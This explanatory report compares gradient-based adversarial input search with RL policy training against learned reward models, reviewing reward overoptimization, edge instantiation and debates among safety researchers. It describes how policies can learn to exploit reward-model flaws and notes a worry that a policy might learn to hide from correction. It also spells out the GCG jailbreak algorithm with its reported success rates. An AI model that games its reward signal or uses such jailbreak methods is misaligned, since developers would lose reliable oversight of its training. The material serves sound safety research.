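# Adversarial input search and policy training: which finds exploits in a learned score, and how hard each optimizes

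## Background: adversarial examples, reward models and the question that joins them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, and developers use its scores to train that system. Both an attacker and a developer training with a reward model use an optimizer to raise a number that a neural network computes. The attacker changes that network's input directly, while the developer changes the weights of the system being trained, which then writes the inputs that the reward model scores.

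Researchers have known since about 2013 that adjusting an input to raise a learned score produces absurd inputs with excellent scores. It is much less clear whether adjusting a policy's weights to raise the score leads to the same absurdities, and the answer matters to anyone who trains AI systems on learned scores.

### One function, two gradients

A neural network's output depends on its input x and its weights θ. For an image classifier, x is a long list of pixel brightnesses, and θ is the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network combines those brightnesses into an output. A gradient lists, for each number in x or θ, how much the output would change if that number changed slightly.

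Ordinary training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. It holds the data fixed and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient with respect to the input, which ordinary training doesn't need, is useful to an attacker. It has one entry per pixel, and the same procedure computes it just as efficiently.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the error. That step is about the smallest difference in brightness an 8-bit image file can record. The classifier labeled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

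Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This total grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. With n = 150,000, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by 10.5, which in a simple logistic classifier multiplies the odds by more than 30,000. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little because its effects mostly cancel, so the attacker needs to know which direction to move each pixel.

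Linear models are vulnerable too, so depth is not the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method, with a larger step, to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They concluded that such models work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that have low probability under it. Researchers call these points off-manifold, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data.

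In this report, a scorer is whatever assigns the number an optimizer maximizes, whether the number is a classifier's confidence, a reward model's output or a win in a game. An exploit is an input or behavior that the scorer rates highly but that is bad by the standard its designers wanted it to represent. For example, the altered panda is an exploit of GoogLeNet's "gibbon" score.

### Where reward models come from

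In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward actions that earned more. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, show that text generation fits this scheme almost perfectly. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the language model is the policy. However, text generation lacks a ready-made reward. In Go, the reward can be based on who wins, but there is no such built-in measure of how helpful an answer is, so developers have to build the reward from human data.

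The standard way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model.

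The fitting step uses a simple formula. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

so a gap of 2 points means about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Every term in this calculation involves a response that some rater saw. No term fixes the score of text unlike anything in the comparisons, and that is where one would expect to find exploits.

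The optimization step repeats a cycle in which the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the responses that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, and 31,000 for the optimization step. Training recipes now have many more stages, and much current training replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, but Lambert still treats learned reward models as a central tool.

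Policy training can lead to overoptimization, in which the score used in training (the proxy reward) keeps rising while a better measure of quality (the gold reward) stalls or falls. Lambert gives two examples. Models learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and that look like something a person might write. They also learn to repeat rare tokens that raise the score because of some accident in how the reward model was fitted, and the resulting text looks a lot like an adversarial example.

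Training does find exploits. It is harder to say whether it finds the strange, off-manifold exploits that a search over inputs finds, or mainly ones close to how the model already writes.

### The two problems side by side

Input search holds the scorer fixed and solves

$$\max_{x} \; r(x)$$

usually for one input at a time. Policy training also holds the scorer fixed, and solves

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)} \big[ r(p, y) \big]$$

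Here θ is the policy's weights, p is a prompt from a collection D, and y is a response that the policy π samples for that prompt. The goal is to find the weights whose responses score highest on average. The same network can be the scorer in both problems.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) apply both gradient-based input search and policy training to the same process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. For the input search, they take a batch of flawed solutions and look for one short sequence that raises the average score as far as possible when inserted into every solution. For the training run, they let a small language model learn from the scores alone. They classify the search as white-box because it needs the scorer's weights and gradients, and the training run as black-box because it needs only the scores. They also list the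 search as producing unnatural text and the training run as producing natural text. Listing the training run's text as natural comes close to answering the question in dispute, and is better read as an observation about their runs than as a defining feature of policy training.

Four differences between the problems could each explain a difference in what the two methods find:

1. Access to the scorer's gradient. A white-box input search receives, at every step, a direction for every number in the input. Policy training in its usual form receives one number per response. The panda shows how much a direction is worth compared with random noise. The difference is not inherent, though: an attacker may have only scores, and some training set-ups do pass the scorer's gradient back into the policy.

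2. One solution per input, or one set of weights for all. An attacker can compute a fresh alteration for each picture. A policy has a single set of weights that must serve every prompt. This is a weaker restriction than it sounds, since one set of weights can still produce a different response to each prompt. A universal trigger, one fixed string that fools the scorer on many inputs, has a harder job.

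3. Freedom to use implausible inputs. An input search can try any arrangement of pixels or tokens unless someone gives it a prior, a model of which inputs are plausible. A policy starts out as a language model that already writes sensible text, and it learns only from responses that it actually produces. If the perfect nonsense string has a probability of one in 10⁴⁰, the policy will never write it, and no score will ever reinforce it. Training could get there only through a chain of intermediate responses, each likely enough to occur and each scoring better than the one before.

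4. Budget. The panda took a single gradient step. A training run can score hundreds of thousands of responses or more, which might make up for a good deal of missing information, although it has to spread that effort over many prompts.

AI safety researchers connected the two subjects early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists learned reward functions among the ways that rewards fail, on the grounds that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and that a reward over a high-dimensional space may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model. The proposal assumes that policy training is good at this kind of search.

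*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, separates the incentive to exploit a reward model from the ability to do so, which such arguments tend to conflate. It rates the incentive as high under RLHF, because exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective, but the ability as only medium. It argues that ability depends on computing power and access to the scorer, and that the "adversary" may be only gradient descent. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but the distinction is the right one, because adversarial input search and policy training reward exploits equally and differ in how well they can find them.

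### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Comparing budgets requires a common unit, and the usual one is KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here P is the trained policy and Q is the model it started from. The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with A half the time and B half the time, and after training it answers A 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if training had changed nothing.

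Developers commonly subtract a multiple β of this divergence from the reward, to hold the policy near its starting point. The penalty is fairly lenient on bizarre responses because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity under the starting model. If the policy always gives a response that the starting model gives one time in a million, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 1.4 points, so switching to that response is worthwhile if it scores more than 1.4 points above the policy's previous average. The one-in-10⁴⁰ string would need a lead of about 9 points, which is large, but a reward model with a bad enough flaw could produce it. In cases like these, the bigger obstacle is that the policy must first come across the response.

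Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a scorer. It draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. The weights don't change, but the selected responses have their own distribution, so its divergence from the original model's can be measured in the same unit. For the model that answers A or B with equal chance, and a scorer that prefers A, best-of-4 returns B only when all four draws are B, which happens one time in sixteen. It returns A about 94% of the time, at a divergence of 0.46 nats. The method can only choose among responses that the model already writes, so even best-of-1,000 would find a one-in-a-million response for only roughly one prompt in a thousand.

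### Edge instantiation

Much of the interest in this subject comes from an older worry about optimizers in general. *Edge instantiation*, an Alignment Forum article that draws on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines the problem as one in which, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, where a human would see it as a very odd instance of the goal or not an instance at all.

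The standard example is a machine that maximizes the number of smiling faces. If there is a fixed amount of matter M and each face uses an amount s, the number of faces is M/s. The objective does not constrain s, so the machine makes each face as small as physics permits and fills the universe with microscopic smileys. Russell (2014) writes more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system that optimizes a function of only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is likely true when the system maximizes the variables in its objective, but not obvious when they need only reach some plausible value. Training on a reward model is maximization, so Russell's claim likely applies to it.

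Obvious fixes tend to move the problem elsewhere. A machine told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material while filling a cauldron may build other machines to move the rest. A machine that gets full reward for four buckets and nothing extra for more may keep filling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

For edge instantiation to happen with a learned score, inputs with very high scores and very bad contents must exist, and the optimizer must reach them. Adversarial examples are strong evidence that such inputs exist. They also show that a search can reach them, but that search usually uses the scorer's gradient and doesn't have to produce anything sensible.

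If policy training also reaches text unlike ordinary writing, making reward models more accurate on ordinary text will not help much, because the errors that matter lie outside it. If training mostly goes no further than producing long-winded, confident answers, careful readers can see the problem and better comparison data can reduce it. Even then, *Edge instantiation* cautions that a system may produce only normal-looking solutions until it can search more widely. In 2022, an open dispute began over how far the analogy with adversarial examples holds, with computer-generated human faces as the test case.

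## The dispute over whether trained networks seek extremes

The faces come from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of objections to the usual argument that advanced AI threatens humanity. Grace disputed Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving one component out of a description of what people want can ruin the result. For example, an AI given every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replied that this only shows what happens when a component is left out entirely. It is little evidence about the effect of small errors, which are the kind to expect from a network trained on a lot of data.

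Faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks trained to produce faces don't leave out the nose. Grace pointed to a website that generates portraits of nonexistent people, where almost none of the faces are obviously misshapen. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network that learns from examples makes different mistakes.

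Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unimpressed: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website shows that a network can produce typical faces, but Soares was asking about the image that scores highest as a face, which nobody had tried to produce for the website.

### Two meanings of "most face-like"

The website used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained together. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real, while improving the discriminator's ability to distinguish those images from photographs.

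In the long argument that followed on the forum LessWrong, some people took "most face-like" to mean the generator's most typical output. One of them set all the generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Others took it to mean the image that the discriminator scores highest. They pointed out that someone who wants a good essay wants the one that does best on some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be one word repeated over and over. Training on a reward model also optimizes for a high score, so the second meaning is the relevant one here.

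Defenders of the analogy answered that modern image generators don't look for that image, however much computing power they get. They sample from a distribution of realistic pictures. Someone who wants a good essay can likewise sample from the distribution of essays, conditional on the essay being good. A little algebra shows why this is much safer than maximizing. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = P(x) \cdot \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

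The scorer supplies P(good | x), which can't exceed 1. If it rates one essay in a thousand as good, conditioning on "good" makes any particular essay at most 1,000 times more likely. A nonsense text with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ rises to 10⁻³⁷ at most, even if the scorer gives it a score of 1.

A bad scorer can still do harm in this scheme, but through plausible outputs. One defender expected the dangerous failure to look like a realistic picture of a corpse when the user had asked for a happy person, rather than a nightmare face. The same argument extended to planning, where a system might generate realistic plans and condition on their being good. The defenders conceded that giving the scorer more weight in such a planner produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

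RLHF gives the scorer a lot of weight. The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by

$$e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This factor has no ceiling, because a reward model's output usually has none. With β at 0.1, each extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. So the safety of conditional sampling doesn't carry over to RLHF, although a real training run may never get near the ideal solution.

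The critics mainly objected that people want a learned measure of value so they can choose things that score highly on it. The measure therefore has to stay accurate while an optimizer searches for high scores, which is much harder than being accurate on typical examples. Staying close to typical examples helps, but it gives up quality whenever the best option is unusual. As a test, one critic proposed training an image generator on everything except faces, then using a classifier to steer it toward faces. The critic predicted that getting good faces this way would be very difficult or impossible. Success would be good evidence that a learned scorer can guide a generator to something new without failing.

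Another commenter made a prediction more closely related to policy training. While the generator and discriminator train together, the discriminator keeps learning, so a trick that fools it soon stops working. The commenter predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning and the generator continued, the generator would start to produce weird, nonhuman images. Similarly, if the developers of a reinforcement learning system stop supplying labels, the policy is free to learn whatever fools the scorer.

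This prediction is about training weights, so it tests Soares's view better than a search over pixels would. If the faces stayed human through a long run against a frozen discriminator, that would strongly support Grace's side. Drift would be weaker evidence about RLHF than it first appears, because the generator receives the discriminator's gradient, while a language model in RLHF normally gets only scores. Researchers have since trained image generators against frozen reward models, which is close to the test the commenter had in mind.

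### Direct and amortized optimization

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge described the disagreement in more general terms. A direct optimizer works out each new case afresh, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from cases to answers, then applies that function to new cases. It is called amortized because learning the function takes a lot of computation, which is spread over every later use.

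Millidge thought direct and amortized optimizers would fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do something arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and more computing power mostly improves its fit to the solutions it learned from. Its behavior should therefore stay near those solutions, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly. Millidge expected advanced AI to be mostly amortized with some direct search, but was highly uncertain about this.

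However, a network might learn to carry out a search internally. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks that compute each output in a fixed number of steps, but also described step-by-step written reasoning as a basic kind of direct optimization. Language models now do a lot of this reasoning before they answer, so the fixed number of steps is less reassuring than it was.

An adversarial input search is direct optimization. A trained policy is amortized when someone uses it, but it may still have learned exploits, because the training run was itself a search for high scores. Millidge's reassuring account applies best when the training data contain good solutions to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from whichever of its own attempts scored well. If one of those attempts scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, the policy can learn the exploit and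 then repeat it with very little computation.

A commenter suggested comparing RLHF, without its KL penalty, with best-of-n sampling on the same reward model. Best-of-n runs a new search for every prompt, while RLHF does its searching during training. Earlier experiments had found differently shaped overoptimization curves for the two methods, so the distinction seems to matter in practice. The commenter also warned that overoptimization is hard to distinguish from poor generalization unless the gold reward is also reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

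### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker in 2022, agreed that learned scorers are easy to fool but blamed the way people propose to use them. Turner criticized a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. An actor that aims only for a high rating is searching for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader was supposed to measure.

Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing what she would rate as working hard. At first the two behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve him. Much later he discovers an adversarial example for his mental model of her. Scribbling certain runes on a blackboard, with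 his head tilted at a certain angle, would earn a rating of 10 million from that model, where ordinary plans get 8 or 9.

The underlying problem, called the optimizer's curse, is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Suppose a grader rates equally good plans, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-rated plan will be overrated by about 1.5 points out of 10 plans, 3.2 out of 1,000, and 4.9 out of a million. This error grows slowly, and a careful user could correct for it. The problem gets much worse if the grader has a few enormous errors, as neural networks seem to, because a wide enough search will find them.

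Turner noted that the problem arises even for simple goals, such as planting flowers or petting dogs. This suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the cause, and that developers should avoid building agents whose goal is a grader's output. But Turner explicitly did not object to using a grader during training to make an agent care about flowers or dogs. The argument is about what a finished agent is trying to do, so it doesn't show that training against a flawed scorer produces an agent that hunts for the scorer's flaws. Such training might instead produce an agent that cares about the task itself, as the same flawed mother might have raised the hardworking child.

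One could test for the difference by giving a trained policy enough information to discover an exploit it was never rewarded for in training. A policy that pursues the exploit resembles the child who cares about ratings, while one that understands the exploit and still does the task resembles the other child. Seeing a policy repeat exploits it was rewarded for wouldn't distinguish the two, since either kind of agent could have learned to do that.

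### Whether a fragile reward model dooms training

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies the worry to several alignment proposals. It rates how likely a main AI system is to exploit a helper, which is another model that developers use to train or check the main one.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
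| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which an imitative model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The table helps explain why the faces argument was inconclusive. Face generators are trained to match a collection of photographs, which makes them closest to imitation learning, while Soares was worried about systems in the top two rows. In the fourth row, a model that consults copies of itself may have good information about its own weaknesses, but it consults the copies to get correct answers, so fooling them would not help.

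Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disagreed with the top row. Greenblatt argued that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as developers keep collecting human judgments. If the policy finds an exploit, people reviewing its responses mark the exploit down, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding it. The reward model only has to be accurate about what the current policy writes. On this view, a fragile reward model requires extra human labels, and Greenblatt expected fewer of them to be needed as models improved. Face generators get similar correction while their discriminators are still learning.

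Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this. If people keep correcting the reward model, Gleave wrote, the worst outcome is a policy that bounces from one adversarial example to the next, "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But Gleave thought the number of labels needed might grow exponentially, where a robust model would need only linear growth. For example, if a reward model has 20 separate quirks that a policy can combine, removing one quirk at a time takes 20 corrections, but removing one combination at a time could take about a million. Gleave also noted that deliberately training models on adversarial examples makes them more robust but still leaves them vulnerable, and saw no reason for RLHF's accidental version to work better. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that language reward models retrained on fresh data have still given high scores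 to gibberish.

Greenblatt answered that RLHF was already a commercial success, and that a policy exploiting its reward model would be a worse product, which companies would notice early and fix. Gleave replied that training a future model to outperform people may take far more optimization than human labelers can keep up with, so the policy would spend a long time training against an outdated reward model. He also worried that rewarding an exploit, even briefly, could strengthen some part of the policy that later learns to hide from correction. Greenblatt saw no reason to expect this.

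Greenblatt's argument is convincing when people can recognize an exploit on sight. Gibberish, the kind of exploit that resembles an adversarial example, is the easiest to recognize, so people will quickly correct a policy that drifts into nonsense. They may not correct one that learns to write persuasive wrong answers. Gleave made a related point about scalable oversight, where the work is too complex for people to judge unaided, so they may never make the corrections that Greenblatt relies on.

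Much of this disagreement is measurable. Greenblatt is right about how much labeling is needed if the labels required to keep a policy from exploiting the reward model rise roughly in proportion to the amount of training, and Gleave is right if exploits keep returning in new forms and each further gain takes several times as many labels as the last. Gleave suggested a procedure that could help to find out: train the policy, collect human judgments of what it does, return it to its earlier weights, and train it again on the corrected reward model, repeating until reviewers approve. The extra rounds would show how much more training and labeling a fragile reward model requires. Comparing the result with a policy that was never reset would also test whether learning an exploit and then unlearning it does lasting damage.

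## Searching inputs with the gradient

How much correction a fragile reward model needs depends partly on how bad its reachable exploits are. A white-box search over inputs gives the best estimate of the worst case, because it can use the reward model's gradient and change inputs freely, which policy training usually can't do.

### Why direction matters

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and a searcher can raise or lower each input by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.0005 and the score rises by 5. If the searcher picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel. A sum of n random +1s and −1s is typically about √n from zero, so the score typically moves by about 100 × 0.0005, or 0.05.

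The directed change moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random change, and this advantage grows as √n. For a photograph made of 150,000 numbers, it is nearly 400. Trying more random changes hardly helps. The best of a million would raise the score by about 0.24. Matching the directed change's rise of 5 would require all 10,000 coin flips to land the right way, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹⁰.

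A searcher without the gradient could still learn every sign in about 10,000 measurements by changing one input at a time and noting whether the score rose. So a search does well if it can build on earlier results about each direction. Policy training can do this because each update changes what the policy writes next, but best-of-n sampling can't because each draw is independent of the others. Using the gradient still takes far less computation, since it gives all 10,000 signs for about as much computation as a few measurements.

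### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this arithmetic into the fast gradient sign method, the single step that altered the panda. A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any particular input it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient as its weights. The method changes the input x by

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where J is the network's error on the correct label y, and ε is the most that any one number may change. To attack a reward model, one would put the reward in place of J. On handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, the method made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

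This takes one long step in a direction that is only right at the start. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error.
3. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
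4. Repeat until the error stops rising.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

A search like this could easily get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each image, the final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the solutions were about as far apart as random points. Each image therefore seems to have a huge number of different exploits, nearly all equally good. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment doesn't rule out a rare exploit with a much higher error, but it does suggest that the usual result of a small-change search depends little on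 where the search starts.

### Carrying the search over to text

Unlike pixels, tokens can't change by tiny amounts, since no token lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, too many to try them all. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to choose which strings to try.

Attackers mostly use GCG for jailbreaks, in which added text gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attack appends a suffix s to the request q and minimizes

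$$L(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid q \oplus s)$$

where y* is a compliant opening to the answer and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. Against a reward model, L would be the reward with its sign reversed. Each round has four steps:

1. Write each suffix token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how L would change if another token took its place.
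2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Pick a batch of single replacements at random from the shortlists, and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Keep the best and start again.

The third step is necessary because swapping a token changes the input a lot, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes. The search is therefore slower and weaker than its image counterpart. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) ran 150 rounds of GCG on each of 50 harmful requests from two benchmarks. The attack succeeded on 44% and 54% of them against Llama 2 7B, and on 28% of both sets against Llama 3 8B, two older open models. PGD, by comparison, fools an undefended image classifier nearly every time. The tasks differ, and more rounds might help, but a failed text search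 is weaker evidence that no exploit exists than a failed image search.

Another approach relaxes the tokens to continuous values. A language model begins by turning each token v into a vector E_v. Instead of choosing one token for position i, the search gives every token a weight p_iv, with the weights summing to 1, and feeds the model the blend

$$e_i = \sum_v p_{iv} E_v$$

Ordinary gradient methods can now adjust the blend weights. The search gradually concentrates them until almost all the weight at each position is on one token, then rounds the blend to that token. The model was not trained on blends, so a blend may score very well while the nearest real string scores badly. A policy can only output real tokens, so a fair comparison with policy training should count only the rounded strings.

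### Maximizing without a limit

The panda and similar adversarial examples are small changes to real images. Limiting the change makes sense for security, where an attacker wants a picture to look innocent, but it fits reward maximization poorly because RLHF doesn't require a response to be a slightly altered copy of a good one. Soares's question about the highest-scoring face was also about maximization without such a limit.

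Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, came close to testing it. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of the score for a class such as "cat", limiting pixels only to the range between black and white. They stopped when the classifier's confidence passed 90%. With an ordinary classifier, the resulting images still looked like noise.

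They did the same with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Real photographs score about 0.3 for a vague caption like "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. The search found images that scored 0.6, but they still looked like noise. So Soares's skepticism was justified for pixel search on ordinary networks.

The exception was a handful of classes in the networks that best resist small-change attacks. In a comparison of images from four networks, searches on the most robust one produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. So if the scorer is good enough, a high-scoring input can look right, at least for a few classes.

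Salvatore and colleagues explain this geometrically, by measuring how many independent directions the high-scoring images varied in. Real images of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, vary in about 10. The images that an ordinary classifier confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every possible image, so a short search from anywhere will reach it. However, the measurement is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because every search began at fresh noise, which already varies in all directions. Images that barely had to move would therefore also give a high number.

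The starting point also matters for policy training. These searches stopped as soon as the score was high enough, so a search that started from noise ended at a nearby input that scored as "cat" but still looked like noise. Searches that started from photographs covered similar, slightly shorter distances. If reward models are like this, a policy that starts from sensible text may find exploits that still look fairly sensible, because those are the nearest.

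### Why the exploits exist

The local linearity explanation is that thousands of tiny effects add up, as in the example of 10,000 inputs, but it is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the attack's direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that they are nearly linear there. Many short steps also work better than one long step, which suggests curvature. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) instead attributes adversarial examples to the boundary between classes, which can tilt so that it lies very close to real images in directions where real images hardly vary.

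Small effects from many tokens may still add up to an exploit even if the network is nonlinear. In that case, no single token changes the score much, and training a policy on one score per response would make it hard to identify which tokens helped. Ordinary RLHF should then miss many exploits that it would find if the scorer's gradient flowed back into the policy.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a very different account. They call any function f of the input a feature. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

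$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

for some positive ρ. It is non-robust if small changes chosen by an attacker can reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy gives a network no reason to avoid such features, since they really do predict the label.

To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabeled. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the features a person can see were consistently paired with the wrong class. A network trained on those images still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns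 that help to classify real photographs. This also explains why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other exploits contain no such patterns. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Alterations found by ordinary PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then altered each training image toward the next class in the list, relabeled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. On unaltered test images, this network gave the correct label only 2.5% of the time and the next class's label 75.9% of the time.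 It had learned from the visible contents of the pictures and had learned nothing about the correct labels from the alterations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that such bugs exist. They claimed only that fixing them would leave the useful but non-robust features in place.

Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which the bugs came from label noise. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels failed after a change of 0.01 per pixel, though a simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9. Stopping training early produced a robust network. Human preference data contain much disagreement, so a reward model fitted too closely to them may well pick up bugs of this kind.

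The kind of attack a search finds seems to depend on how much it may change the input. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether successful attacks on one network also changed the outputs of four others trained in the same way. When each pixel could change by up to 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks left the other networks nearly unaffected, which marks them as bugs. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Bugs were also fragile. In a test on attacks designed not to transfer to other networks, random crops, rotations and color changes restored the right answer about 86% of the time, while ordinary attacks nearly always survived.

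This result is the most useful one here for predicting what a trained policy will do. A policy writes a slightly different response every time, so an exploit earns consistent rewards only if it still works when the response varies. Training can also change the policy's responses a great deal. This suggests that policy training will mostly find features, meaning patterns that went with better responses in the preference data, such as length or a confident tone. Those exploits should also raise the scores of other reward models trained on the same data, so averaging the scores of several such models would catch bugs but miss much of what the policy learns.

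Cleaning the data may not be enough either. Ilyas and colleagues produced a fairly robust network by ordinary training on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the non-robust features came back. Their network's accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a network trained directly on attacks kept 61.6%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. They describe the features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. If they are right, a scorer trained by a different method could check a policy better than another copy of the same reward model.

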